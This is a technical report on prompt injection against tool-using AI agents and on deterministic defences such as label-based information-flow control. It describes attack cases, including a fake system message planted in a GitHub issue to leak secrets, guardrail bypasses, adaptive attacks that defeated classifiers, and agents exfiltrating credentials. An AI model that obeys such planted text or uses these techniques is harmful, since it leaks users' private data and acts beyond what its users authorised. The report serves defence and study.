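# Deterministic controls against prompt injection: tracking data, separating privileges and checking what leaves

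## How injected text becomes an action, and two ways to stop it

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a large language model. Such software usually gives the model its developer's instructions along with text from other sources, and an attacker who can write part of that text can add their own instructions. The software developer Simon Willison proposed the name in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (2022). The early cases were mostly pranks, such as a translation prompt that produced a rude sentence instead of a translation. Attacks could do more harm once developers connected models to email accounts, code repositories and payment systems. The form that matters most for these AI agents is indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page, email or file that an agent will read while working for someone else.

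There are two kinds of defence. One tries to make the model, or a second model guarding it, recognise and resist the planted text. The other assumes that the model will sometimes follow the planted text, and uses ordinary code to decide which of the resulting actions to allow.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An agent can act because the software around the model treats some of that text as requests, in a loop:

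1. The software assembles the context, meaning everything the model will read: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), a description of each available tool, and the user's request.
2. The model reads the context and writes either a final answer or a tool call, a structured request that names a function and its arguments, such as `send_email` with an address and a body.
3. The software runs that function, normally with the user's own access rights.
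4. The software appends the result to the context.
5. The model reads the longer context and writes its next tool call or its answer.

A task can take many rounds. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark for agents under attack, includes tasks that need up to 18 tool calls.

The attacker's text enters at step 4, because a tool call may return a stranger's email or web page. The damage happens at step 3 of a later round. Between steps 2 and 3, the tool call exists only as text, so code placed there can still block it. Most reads do little harm by themselves. The main risk comes from consequential actions, which are calls that change something or send data out.

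### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

Willison named the attack after SQL injection, an older flaw with a known fix. Programs use SQL to query databases. An unsafe program builds a query by joining `select * from users where username = '`, whatever a visitor typed, and a closing quotation mark. A visitor who types `'; drop table users;` closes the quotation early, and the database runs the rest as a command to delete the table. The fix is a parameterised query, in which the program sends `select * from users where username = ?` and supplies the username separately. The query's structure is fixed before the username arrives, so the database treats the username only as a value.

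Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that this works because SQL has a grammar, which lets a parser tell code from data. Natural language has no such grammar, and developers train models to follow instructions wherever they appear. David C's December 2025 post for Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, explains that a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens so far, and nothing in that process distinguishes commands from data. Developers can mark untrusted passages or train the model to give them less weight, but both measures add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

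In 2022 Willison hoped for an interface with separate inputs for instructions and data. One GPT-3 model already had both, but injections placed in the data input still worked. By April 2023 he thought separating instructions from data was "extremely difficult, if not impossible" on the architectures of the time.

Better parsing would not remove a further difficulty. The data an agent reads often should influence what the agent does, unlike a username in a login form, which should never influence what the database does. For example, one AgentDojo task asks the agent to pay the bill in a certain file, and the agent has to get the payee and the amount from that file. Preventing data from having any influence on actions would stop injection attacks, but it would also stop the agent from paying the bill.

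David C therefore prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges induces to use its privileges for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls language models "inherently confusable" and advises designers to limit what a confused model can do.

### An attack through a public issue

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) gives an example that covers the whole path from injected text to action. A software project keeps its code on GitHub, where anyone can file an issue (a public bug report or request). The maintainers run an agent that sorts incoming issues. It has tools to read an issue, read a file in the repository, write a file and post a public comment.

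An attacker files an issue whose title reports a broken build on macOS. The body contains a plausible error log and a polite request for help, followed by a paragraph written to look like a system message. In that paragraph, the attacker claims that the user is a maintainer who has already authorised access to the repository's secrets. The attacker then instructs the agent to read `.env`, a file in which developers commonly keep passwords and access keys, to post the contents as a reply, and not to mention the instruction.

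The agent calls `read_issue`, and the software appends the result to the context. The error log and the false system message arrive together, as "one continuous string of text" in Microsoft's words. If the model follows the false message, it next calls `read_file(".env")`. The software runs the call because the agent is allowed to read files, and the passwords enter the context. The model then calls `post_comment` with the passwords in the body, which puts them on a public page where the attacker can read them. Each call was well formed and used a tool the agent was supposed to have, and no one guessed a password or exploited a bug in GitHub.

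Researchers have carried out very similar attacks on real products. The security company Invariant Labs, in *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), tested Claude 4 Opus with GitHub's server for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way to connect models to tools. The user only asked the agent to look at the open issues of a public repository. One issue contained an injection that led the agent to copy material from the user's private repositories, including the user's salary and plans to move abroad, into a public pull request (a proposed change to the code). The client asked for confirmation of each tool call by default, but Invariant Labs noted that many users switch to "Always Allow". It also stressed that the server's code contained no flaw, so GitHub could not patch the problem there.

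InfoQ's *Indirect Prompt Injection Exploits GitHub's AI Agent to Leak Private Repository Data* (2026) describes the same thing happening a year later to GitHub's own Agentic Workflows. Noma Security found a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. It could read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones, and post comments. An outsider only had to open an issue and wait for it to be assigned. GitHub had guardrails against this, but Noma reported that the word "Additionally" was enough to get an injection past them.

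*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) is named for the three conditions these attacks share: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with the outside. The triage agent meets them through `read_file`, `read_issue` and `post_comment`, respectively. Removing any one prevents the theft but may leave the agent of little use. Outside communication is the hardest to remove completely, because web requests, images loaded from an address the attacker chose, and links the user clicks can all carry data.

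The trifecta describes only data theft. If the attacker had used the planted paragraph to get the triage agent to overwrite a build script, the attack would not have needed private data or a way to send data out.

### Detection and deterministic checks

Security engineers distinguish between these two harms. Posting the passwords violates confidentiality, which concerns who may read a piece of data. Rewriting a build script at a stranger's request violates integrity, which concerns how far to trust a piece of data and what it may influence. An agent needs both kinds of protection, and a defence can be good at one and poor at the other.

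Detection covers every defence that relies on a model or classifier to recognise or resist malicious text, including filters on incoming content, special training and warnings in the system prompt. Every such defence has an error rate, which is often high against a determined attacker. A deterministic check is a rule that ordinary code runs outside the model. It gives the same verdict whenever the call, the settings and the labels are the same. Labels are marks on data that record its integrity and confidentiality. Narisetty and colleagues call these checks "out-of-band" because they operate outside the channel that carries the attacker's text.

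A deterministic rule works the same way every time, even if it is a bad rule. One that lets the triage agent comment on any issue with any text will always let the passwords through. The advantage for the defender is that the attacker's wording no longer matters. An attacker can keep rephrasing the false system message until a version works on the model, but a rule that forbids private data in public comments will still block the comment, provided it has the right information about which data are private.

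Microsoft's *Information-flow control* offers a rule of thumb for what such rules must cover: anything an agent can do at a user's request, it can also do because the model made a mistake or an attacker injected instructions.

The classical name for a check of this sort is a reference monitor. Narisetty and colleagues take from the security literature of the 1970s the three requirements it has to meet, and each is easy to miss in an agent:

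- *Always invoked.* Every action has to pass through the monitor. If the triage agent also has a command line from which it can send web requests, a check on `post_comment` guards one door of two.
- *Tamperproof.* The agent must have no means of altering the monitor. A rules file inside the repository fails if `write_file` can change it.
- *Small enough to verify.* People have to be able to establish that the monitor does what they intend. Narisetty and colleagues note that this becomes harder when a language model writes the rules.

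### What the attacker can do

Claims that a defence works depend on what its designers assume the attacker can do, and most published work on deterministic checks uses the same threat model. In Narisetty and colleagues' version, the system prompt and the user's own words are trusted. Everything else is untrusted, including web pages, emails, files, tool results, messages from other agents and the agent's stored memory. The attacker controls at least one of these untrusted sources, knows the whole design including the defence, and can keep refining an attack against that defence (an adaptive attack). The attacker does not control the model's weights or the code that enforces the checks.

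*Kairos* (2026) sets nearly the same boundaries. It also assumes the attacker can't reach the operator, who writes the rules, or the host machine. Besides stealing data and making changes the user didn't request, its attacker may try to get an untrusted value into an argument that should be trusted, such as the account number in a payment the user requested, or to leave something behind that affects later sessions.

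*Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (2026) uses a harsher variant, with attackers ranging from a naive one to a fully compromised model that obeys every injected instruction, tries every attack in the library and floods the human approver with requests. That last case is unrealistic for today's models but informative, because any remaining security must come from the checks and the people behind them. The paper excludes covert channels and denial of service.

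The weakest assumption is probably that the user's request can be trusted. People paste text from elsewhere into their requests, and any injection in that text carries the user's authority.

### Injections found on the open web

The attackers found on public web pages so far are much less capable than the one in the threat model. In April 2026 Google reported the results of searching Common Crawl, a public archive of monthly web snapshots that each cover two to three billion pages. Google searched for known phrases, used its Gemini model to classify the matches, and had people review the results. Most of the injections were pranks, attempts to promote a business in AI answers, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to keep AI agents away. A small number aimed to steal data, and some tried to delete files on the reader's machine, but these looked like experiments by individual site owners.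 The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Google didn't publish the counts behind that percentage, and a search for known phrases will miss injections that are worded unusually.

Khodayari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 1.2 billion URLs for *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* and confirmed about 15,300 injections on 11,700 pages, or roughly one page in 100,000. About 70% of the injections were in parts of the page that a browser does not display. In 5,200 controlled trials with 13 models, smaller models reading plain text followed the injected instructions most often, at a rate of up to 8%.

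Neither study could have caught an attack aimed at one particular agent. The AI Incident Database records one such attack from February 2026, in which someone reportedly obtained publishing credentials for Cline, a coding tool, by using prompt injection against its issue-triage agent together with a weakness in Cline's build system. An unauthorised version of Cline's package then went out to users.

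### AgentDojo

Field data of this kind cannot show how well a defence works, so researchers use benchmarks. Most published figures on deterministic checks come from the AgentDojo benchmark, which simulates four working environments, called suites, filled with invented emails, messages, bookings and accounts. Each suite has user tasks (such as "How many appointments do I have today?") and injection tasks, which are the attacker's goals (such as sending as much money as possible to the attacker's account). Debenedetti and colleagues pair every user task with every injection task in the same suite, which gives the 629 security cases.

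| Suite | Tools | User tasks | Injection tasks | Security cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 24 | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Slack | 11 | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 28 | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 11 | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 74 | 97 | 27 | 629 |

The benchmark places each injection where a third party could realistically have written it and where the agent will come across it during the task. Code then compares the environment before and after the run to check whether the agent completed the user's task and whether it achieved the attacker's goal. Debenedetti and colleagues did not use a language model as judge because an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge.

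They report three measures. Benign utility is the share of the 97 user tasks that the agent completes with no attack present. Utility under attack is the share of the 629 attack cases in which it completes the user's task without harmful side effects. The targeted attack success rate is the share of those 629 cases in which the attacker achieves their goal, so a rate of 1% means about six cases. The 629 cases overlap a good deal because they use only 27 attacker goals.

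The standard attack is a message telling the agent to carry out the malicious task before the original one. More capable models tended to be easier to attack in the 2024 tests, partly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when they tried to follow it. A low attack success rate is therefore weak evidence that a defence works unless it is compared with the rate for the same model without the defence.

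## How far detection and model training go

Developers can try to stop injected text by marking it when the software assembles the context, training the model to disregard it, or running a classifier over each tool result before the model reads it or over the model's output before the software acts on it. These defences usually do well against attacks their designers have seen. Determined attackers have broken most of the published defences they have targeted, although the newest models resist injection far better than those of a year earlier.

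### How the defences work

The easiest method is to change the prompt. Spotlighting puts markers around passages so that the model can tell trusted text from untrusted text. Prompt sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model still follows it. Neither technique changes the model, which can still follow an injection in the untrusted text.

Instruction ranking, usually called the instruction hierarchy, builds a similar distinction into the model. The developer trains the model on conflicting instructions from different sources so that it learns to obey the system prompt over the user, and the user over tool results. The ranking is a learned tendency, so it can fail. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests of the method on GPT-4o-mini in which existing attacks, with no adaptation, scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means every attack works.

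Adversarial fine-tuning is further training on examples of injections. Two research systems, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, reserve part of the prompt for data and train the model to ignore any instructions there. This works only if the model generalises from the attacks it was trained on to new ones, and adding examples doesn't guarantee that. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, describes a case in which training on more attacks left agents easier to hijack, and warns that a large collection of attacks may consist of repeats of the same one.

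Classifiers are separate models that guard the main one. Protect AI's detector, Meta's PromptGuard and the academic PIGuard are fine-tuned versions of BERT, a small and fairly old language model. They are trained on harmless prompts and known attacks, and they flag text that resembles the attacks. DataFilter instead tries to remove the injection and pass on the rest. Anthropic uses both input and output classifiers in some products. Its "probes" inspect tool results before the model acts on them, and its "auto mode" adds a classifier that can block a dangerous tool call. The auto mode classifier runs where a deterministic check would, but its decision still comes from a model.

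Two other research detectors look for the effects of an injection instead of its wording. DataSentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret key while ignoring the text under inspection. If the model fails to repeat the key, the text has probably hijacked it. MELON runs the agent twice, the second time with the user's request replaced by a request to summarise the tool results. If the same tool call appears in both runs, it probably came from the tool results and not from the user's request.

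### Twelve defences against attackers who adapt

Results on fixed attacks can look excellent. VentureBeat reports that Meta's LlamaFirewall, which combines PromptGuard with a second model that audits the agent's behaviour, cut attack success on AgentDojo from 17.6% to 1.75%. MetaSecAlign's designers reported a 2% attack success rate on the same benchmark.

In *The Attacker Moves Second* (October 2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, argued that such figures are poor evidence because a real attacker can study the defence before choosing an attack. They presented attacks on twelve defences. For most of these, the attack success rate originally reported was near zero.

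The attacks share one loop. The attacker proposes an injection, runs it against the defended system, scores the result, and uses the score to write a better injection. The group tried four versions:

- *Gradient attacks* use the model's internal calculations to work out which tokens to change. They were the least reliable.
- *Reinforcement learning* has a language model write the injections and adjusts that model's weights towards the ones that score well.
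- *Search* keeps a pool of injections and has a language model produce variations on the best ones.
- *Human red-teaming* took the form of an online competition with more than 500 participants.

Ten of the twelve defences are meant to stop prompt injection. The automated attacks did the following to them:

| Defence | Type | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Prompt marking | Above 95% |
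| Prompt sandwiching | Prompt marking | Above 95% |
| StruQ | Fine-tuning | Every case tested |
| MetaSecAlign | Fine-tuning | 96% |
| Protect AI | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PromptGuard | Classifier | Above 90% |
| Model Armor (Google) | Classifier | Above 90% |
| PIGuard | Classifier | 71% |
| Data Sentinel | Secret key | Every case tested |
| MELON | Second run | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the method |

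The other two defences target jailbreaks, in which the user tries to make the model misbehave, and they did no better. The group largely tested each defence on the tests its designers had used, so the table does not rank the defences against each other. The group also tested PromptGuard without the auditing model that Meta pairs with it.

The automated search and the human participants both attempted a subset of the scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of these and the participants in 100%, counting a scenario as broken if at least one person broke it.

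Many of the successful injections were mundane. One that beat prompt sandwiching was written as an access policy and presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's. Sandwiching reminds the model of the user's task, which doesn't help when the injection is presented as part of that task. Another got past Protect AI's detector because it was written as a note about a company policy that required staff to log every calendar change by deleting a particular file. Real office notes look much the same, so a classifier strict enough to block this one would also block a lot of legitimate text.

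These are worst-case results. The attackers had large amounts of computing power and as many tries as they needed. After every attempt, the search program also received each classifier's confidence score, feedback that few real attackers have.

### Tests with a weaker attacker

*AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) took away most of those advantages. Its attacker doesn't know which defence the agent uses and learns only how often an injection worked. A language model suggests improvements to the injection over six rounds per target.

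On an agent running GPT-4o-mini, PIGuard stopped all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but let 28.0% of the adapted ones succeed. With DataFilter, the success rate rose from 12.6% for fixed attacks to 33.4% for adapted ones, and with Protect AI's detector it rose from 7.2% to 15.4%. These rates are far below those in the 2025 study, as expected with a weaker attacker, but they are much too high for an agent that can send payments. The choice of model mattered at least as much as the choice of filter. With PIGuard on Gemini 2.5 Flash, adapted attacks succeeded 4.6% of the time. On Claude Haiku 4.5, the fixed attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time with no defence.

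The stricter filters, PIGuard and Protect AI's detector, reduced the agent's benign utility by a quarter to a half on every model because they removed harmless content that the agent needed.

An attack's success also depends on how much the user leaves open. Adapted attacks on the PIGuard agent succeeded 17.3% of the time when the user named the action and all its details, and 54.2% of the time when the user left the choice of action to outside content, as in a request to do everything on a to-do list. An attacker who can write on the to-do list can add an item that looks like all the others. Defences that track where data came from did not depend on wording in this way, provided their policies were correct.

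### Success rates for current models

Developers have meanwhile made the models themselves much more resistant. In a November 2025 test by the security company Gray Swan, attacks on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Some rival models did far worse, with rates as high as 92%, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. By May 2026, Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* reported success rates against Claude Opus 4.7 of roughly 0.1% on single attempts and 5 to 6% after 100 adaptive attempts, on Gray Swan's Agent Red Teaming benchmark. Narisetty and colleagues describe the earlier test as one of coding agents, so the two sets of figures may not be directly comparable.

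Anthropic has since stopped using that benchmark because its models were scoring close to the maximum. The testing report it released with Claude Opus 5 in July 2026, called a system card, used a newer Gray Swan benchmark. It contains 1,130 attacks that people wrote in a competition against frontier models, chosen because they worked on several models. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, 2026) describes an earlier public round, in which 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models and every model failed at least once.

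On the new benchmark, an attacker had a 0.2% chance of success against Opus 5 with one attempt and 2.0% within 15. The chances were 3.1% and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, and 16.5% within 15 attempts against Meta's Muse Spark. Anthropic ran its own models without extra safeguards and the others through their public services, which may have had extra safeguards. The attacks are a fixed set, so the benchmark measures how well old attacks work on a new model. An attacker tailoring attacks to Opus 5 might do better.

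Anthropic tested coding agents with an automated attacker that had been refined against earlier models and made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. Against Opus 5, 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the 40 scenarios. With probes switched on, the success rate fell to 0.18% and the number of scenarios with a successful attack fell to 4. In a browser test with 129 scenarios and ten attempts at each, attacks succeeded in 11 scenarios without safeguards and in none with auto mode.

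The Decoder based its headline, *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, on that last result. Zero failures in 129 scenarios is good, but even if the scenarios were a random sample of real use, the true failure rate could still be around 2%. The choice of attacks matters more than the sample size. In *The safety number that was zero until someone tried*, Heaton (2026) reports that an outside firm tested Claude Code's auto mode on 72 scenarios, ten times each, and measured an attack success rate of 0.00%. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then succeeded in roughly 60 to 80% of a small number of runs, using an attack that never told the model to do anything harmful.

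Comparable figures from other developers are harder to find. In March 2026, VentureBeat found that OpenAI and Google did not publish injection rates by product or by number of attempts. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) reports that OpenAI has since scored GPT-6 Sol's robustness at 99.99% against direct injection and 97.13% against indirect injection. The indirect injection score implies a failure rate of almost 3%, but it comes from OpenAI's own test and can't be compared with Gray Swan's results.

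The best independent comparison is Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, launched in December 2026. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports a 2.3% chance of compromise within 15 attacks for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. The figure for Nvidia's open-weight Nemotron 3.5 Super VL was 94.3%, so good results for the leading models don't carry over to an agent built on a different one.

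### What repetition does to a small rate

An attacker can usually try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, then all *n* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

At 0.1% per attempt, this gives 9.5% after 100 attempts. At 4.7% per attempt, it gives 99%. The measured rates are lower:

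| Model | One attempt | Number of attempts | Expected if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | about 0.1% | 100 | 9.5% | 5–6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |

So the attempts are correlated, most likely because some scenarios are much easier to attack than others. In Anthropic's coding test, 0.56% of 8,000 attempts succeeded, or about 45. If those successes had been spread at random, they would have reached about 27 of the 40 scenarios, but they reached only 13. The attempts may also resemble one another. If an attacker keeps rewording one idea, 100 attempts test far fewer than 100 ideas.

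This is reassuring in one way, because persistence does not always pay. Many agents, doing many tasks, might withstand a long series of attempts. But the average can hide a serious risk to a few. Suppose that 7% of deployments give way once in every 70 attempts and the rest never do. The average rate for one attempt is then 0.1%, and about 5.3% of deployments fail within 100 attempts, which is close to the figures for Opus 4.7. Yet anyone running one of the weak deployments has a 76% chance of being hijacked within those 100 attempts, and probably has no way of knowing beforehand that theirs is one of them. (The 7% is invented for illustration, and other splits would fit the data too.)

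Attackers can also reuse successful injections. One injection on a public page reaches every agent that reads the page, and *Current State of AI Agent Security* (Zou, 2025) reports that 15 to 50% of attacks transfer from one model to another. An attacker can therefore practise on their own copy of an agent and use only the injection that succeeds. But Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the details of the target system, and that repeated failures give the defender more chances to notice.

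### What the developers say

The companies that publish these figures do not claim that training and classifiers are enough. OpenAI said in December 2025 that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. Anthropic expects that its model-level defences will always miss some attacks, and writes that they therefore "can't stand alone". Microsoft combines spotlighting and a classifier with FIDES, a deterministic system based on information-flow control, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

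Anthropic also gives an example in which its model-level defences had nothing to detect. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher sent an employee a friendly email with a prompt to paste into Claude Code. The prompt looked like routine setup work, but one step was to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from the user, so ranking instructions by source would have given it priority. Anthropic concluded that only limits on the agent's files and network connections would have stopped the theft.

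### What detection adds

Detection is still worth having alongside deterministic checks because it reduces the number of attacks that reach them, as the probes did in Anthropic's coding test. Most of the injections found on the open web so far are crude, and classifiers handle crude attacks best. Nasr and colleagues also consider detectors useful, if limited, against unsophisticated attackers. But multiplying the error rates of two detectors gives the error rate of the pair only if they fail independently, and the adaptive attacks of 2025 got past combinations of filters as well as single ones.

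An operator can also add a detection classifier to an agent without first specifying which actions are acceptable. Deterministic checks require that specification, which is difficult to write for a general assistant whose users may ask for almost anything.

Its most important role is probably against harms that consist only of text. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a supplier's safety report that contains a hidden instruction to leave out a product recall. The agent makes one harmless call to read the file and then writes a misleading summary. It sends nothing out and changes nothing, so a rule about consequential actions has nothing to block. The damage comes later, when the user relies on the summary. The business promotions that Google found on the open web work roughly this way.

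A system that tracks labels could warn the user that the summary draws on untrusted text, but the same warning would apply to every summary of an outside document, accurate or not. To tell which summaries are misleading, the model, a classifier or the reader has to judge the content, and any of them can be wrong. The successful attack on Data Sentinel involved no tool call. It turned a request to judge the sentiment of a text into a request to classify it as spam, mostly by redefining what the labels meant.

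## Labelling data and checking the labels before a tool runs

A rule that keeps private data out of public comments needs a record of where each piece of text came from and who may read it. Information-flow control keeps this record in labels. The software labels each piece of data that enters the agent, passes the labels on to everything derived from that data, and checks them before each tool call.

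In *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025) set out the theory for agents that use tools. They also built FIDES, the Microsoft system that most of the implementations below draw on.

### Labels and how they combine

Each label has an integrity part and a confidentiality part. In the simplest scheme, integrity is either trusted or untrusted, and confidentiality is either public or private. The text of a public GitHub issue is (untrusted, public), because anyone can write and read it. A file of passwords written by the project's maintainers is (trusted, private).

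An order, written ⊑, ranks the labels by how much they restrict the data. Trusted ⊑ untrusted, because untrusted data may influence fewer actions. Public ⊑ private, because private data may go to fewer places. The order is partial, so it leaves some pairs unranked. For example, neither (untrusted, public) nor (trusted, private) ranks above the other, because each is stricter than the other in one part.

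The join, written ⊔, combines two labels into the least restrictive label that is at least as strict as both:

- trusted ⊔ untrusted = untrusted
- public ⊔ private = private
- (untrusted, public) ⊔ (trusted, private) = (untrusted, private)

A set of labels with such an order, in which every pair has a join, is called a join-semilattice. Most writing on the subject calls it a lattice, although a lattice also has the opposite operation, the meet, which agents don't need.

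The join produces the same combined label whatever order an agent reads things in, and reading something new can only leave that label the same or make it stricter. An agent that reads one stranger's email and then fifty trusted files still has an untrusted context.

Two levels of confidentiality are too few for most organisations, where different people are allowed to read different documents. The label can instead be the set of people allowed to read the data. Fewer readers means a stricter label. The join of two labels is their intersection, because only people allowed to read both sources may read a text based on them.

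Microsoft gives an example. Alex asks an agent to deal with the unanswered emails in an inbox. One is from Priya and contains a preview of the quarterly sales figures, so its readers are {Alex, Priya}. Another is from Marco, who would like to know the figures but isn't yet authorised to, and its readers are {Alex, Marco}. After the agent has read both, any reply it writes has the label

{Alex, Priya} ∩ {Alex, Marco} = {Alex}.

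Marco is not in that set, so the agent may not send him the reply automatically. If Priya had copied Marco into her email, the set would have been {Alex, Marco} and the agent could have sent the reply. Even with no attacker, as in this example, the check catches a model that mentions the wrong thing to the wrong person.

Integrity labels can also be sets of the people who might have written the data. The join of two such labels is their union. If Ann or Bob could have edited one document and Bob or Carol another, any of the three might have contributed to a summary of both.

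### How labels pass through the model

Code that knows the source of a tool's output can label that output. The model's output is harder to label, because the model reads its whole context at once and there is no dependable way to tell which passages shaped a given sentence. The basic method of Costa and colleagues assumes that they all did. The software keeps a label for the context and updates it by joining it with the label of each new message. Whatever the model writes next gets the resulting label, including any tool call and its arguments.

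Once the tool has run, its result gets the label

call ⊔ arguments ⊔ everything the tool may have read.

Any stored data that the tool may have changed gets the same label. If an agent copies a stranger's text into a calendar entry, the entry becomes untrusted, and so does the context of any agent that later reads it. This works only if the developer knows what each tool can read and write. That is easy to establish for `read_issue`, but for a tool that runs arbitrary shell commands, the safe assumption is that it may have read every file on the machine.

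The method records every influence that passes through the context, but it also records many that did not happen. For example, a reply to Marco that says only "Thanks, I'll call you tomorrow" still has the label {Alex}. Researchers have proposed finer methods for estimating which inputs affected the output.

### The two basic rules

With labels on the call and its arguments, ordinary code can apply rules to them. Costa and colleagues describe two that cover most cases.

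The first is the trusted-action rule. Let ℓ₀ be the label on the decision to call a tool, and ℓ₁ to ℓₙ the labels on its arguments. A consequential action may run only if

ℓ₀ ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = (trusted, anything).

This rule allows a tool call only if nothing untrusted was in the context when the model chose the tool and wrote its arguments. An injection can't trigger a call that the rule governs, because the injected text would make the context untrusted.

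The second is the permitted-flow rule. If an argument has the set of readers S and the tool would send it to the recipients R, the call may run only if

R ⊆ S,

which means that every recipient may already read the data. This rule does not prevent injections. It limits what they can achieve, since an attacker who has taken over the agent still can't make it send data to anyone who lacks the right to see them.

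Requiring both rules for every tool that sends something would be the safest policy, but it would make the agent tiresome to use. An agent that had read a single outside email could no longer send a routine message to a colleague, and a user could never share a document with someone new. Microsoft's example policy for posting to a Teams channel therefore accepts either condition. The policy lists the channel's members and crosses off everyone already allowed to read the message. If the context is trusted or nobody is left on the list, the message goes out. Otherwise the software asks the user and names the people who would gain access.

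| Context | May every recipient read the data? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted | Yes | The message goes out |
| Trusted | No | The message goes out, as a deliberate disclosure |
| Untrusted | Yes | The message goes out, and nobody learns anything they weren't allowed to know |
| Untrusted | No | The software asks the user |

Security researchers call this arrangement robust declassification. Declassification means deliberately releasing data to people its label doesn't allow to see it, and it is robust if an attacker can't cause the release. A person needs to review only the combination that data theft requires.

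The either-or rule lets an attacker choose the words of a message, as long as the recipients are allowed to read everything in it. For example, an injected email could lead the agent to tell Alex's finance team, in Alex's name, to pay a new supplier. The rule therefore suits tools where the main danger is disclosure. Payments and file changes need the trusted-action rule.

It also depends heavily on what is labelled as trusted. In the story of Alex and Marco, if the company labelled all internal mail as trusted, the first condition would allow the reply even if the permitted-flow rule didn't, and Marco would get the sales figures.

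### The triage agent, call by call

The attack on the triage agent from the start of this report illustrates the rules. The version below uses the settings in Microsoft's walkthrough. `post_comment` accepts only public data, because anyone can read the comments. `write_file` cannot run in an untrusted context. The two reading tools have no restrictions, but their results carry labels. At the start, the context contains only the developer's instructions and the user's request, so it is labelled (trusted, public).

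| Call | Result of the check | Context label afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| `read_issue` | Allowed | (untrusted, public) |
| `read_file(".env")` | Allowed | (untrusted, private) |
| `post_comment` with the passwords | Refused, because the context is private | (untrusted, private) |
| `write_file`, if the attacker had asked for it | Refused, because the context is untrusted | (untrusted, private) |

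The model still follows the false system message, and the passwords still enter the context, but the passwords can't leave through `post_comment`, however the attacker words the issue. When a call fails the check, the software either blocks it or shows the user the tool's name and the label that caused the failure, depending on the settings.

The same reasoning applies to the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated on GitHub's server. A public issue is (untrusted, public) and a file from a private repository is (trusted, private). Their join is (untrusted, private), which the agent may not send to a public page. An agent that stays within public repositories never picks up private data, and one that stays within private repositories never becomes untrusted under GitHub's labels, so both can finish their work without asking anyone for approval.

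An attacker could still make the agent post a link to malware under the project's name. After the first call, the context is untrusted but public, and these settings let the agent post comments in that state because its job is to answer bug reports. A stricter setting on `post_comment` would prevent the attack but would also block every automatic reply to a stranger's issue.

### What the guarantee covers

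Costa and colleagues show that a system of this kind can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that changing the private data changes nothing an outsider can see, as long as the agent takes the same steps. Formally, suppose d₁ and d₂ are two possible states of all the data the tools can reach, with the same public data but different private data. If g is the combined effect of the steps the agent takes when run on d₁, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also contain the same public data.

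The proof assumes that the model is deterministic, meaning that the same context always produces the same output, but not that it behaves sensibly. The property concerns secrecy, but integrity labels work the same way, with untrusted data in place of private data and consequential actions in place of public outputs. An operator who accepts the either-or rule deliberately gives up part of the guarantee, because the rule allows disclosures from a trusted context.

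The same checkpoint can enforce safety properties, which forbid particular events in the record of a run. For example, it can limit each task to one payment, or block the agent from sending email after it has opened a certain folder. These rules need a log of earlier calls as well as the current labels. The log is simple to add because every call already passes through the checkpoint.

Explicit secrecy holds the agent's steps fixed, so it doesn't cover what the agent's choice of steps reveals. Suppose a user asks an agent to refresh the company's public status page if last night's incident report mentions lost customer data. The report is labelled (trusted, private). The tool `refresh_status_page` takes no arguments and only updates a time stamp. The agent reads the report, finds that customers did lose data, and refreshes the page. The trusted-action rule allows the call because the context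 is trusted, and the permitted-flow rule doesn't block it because there are no arguments to check. Yet anyone who knows about the request can see whether the time stamp changed and work out whether the report mentions lost customer data.

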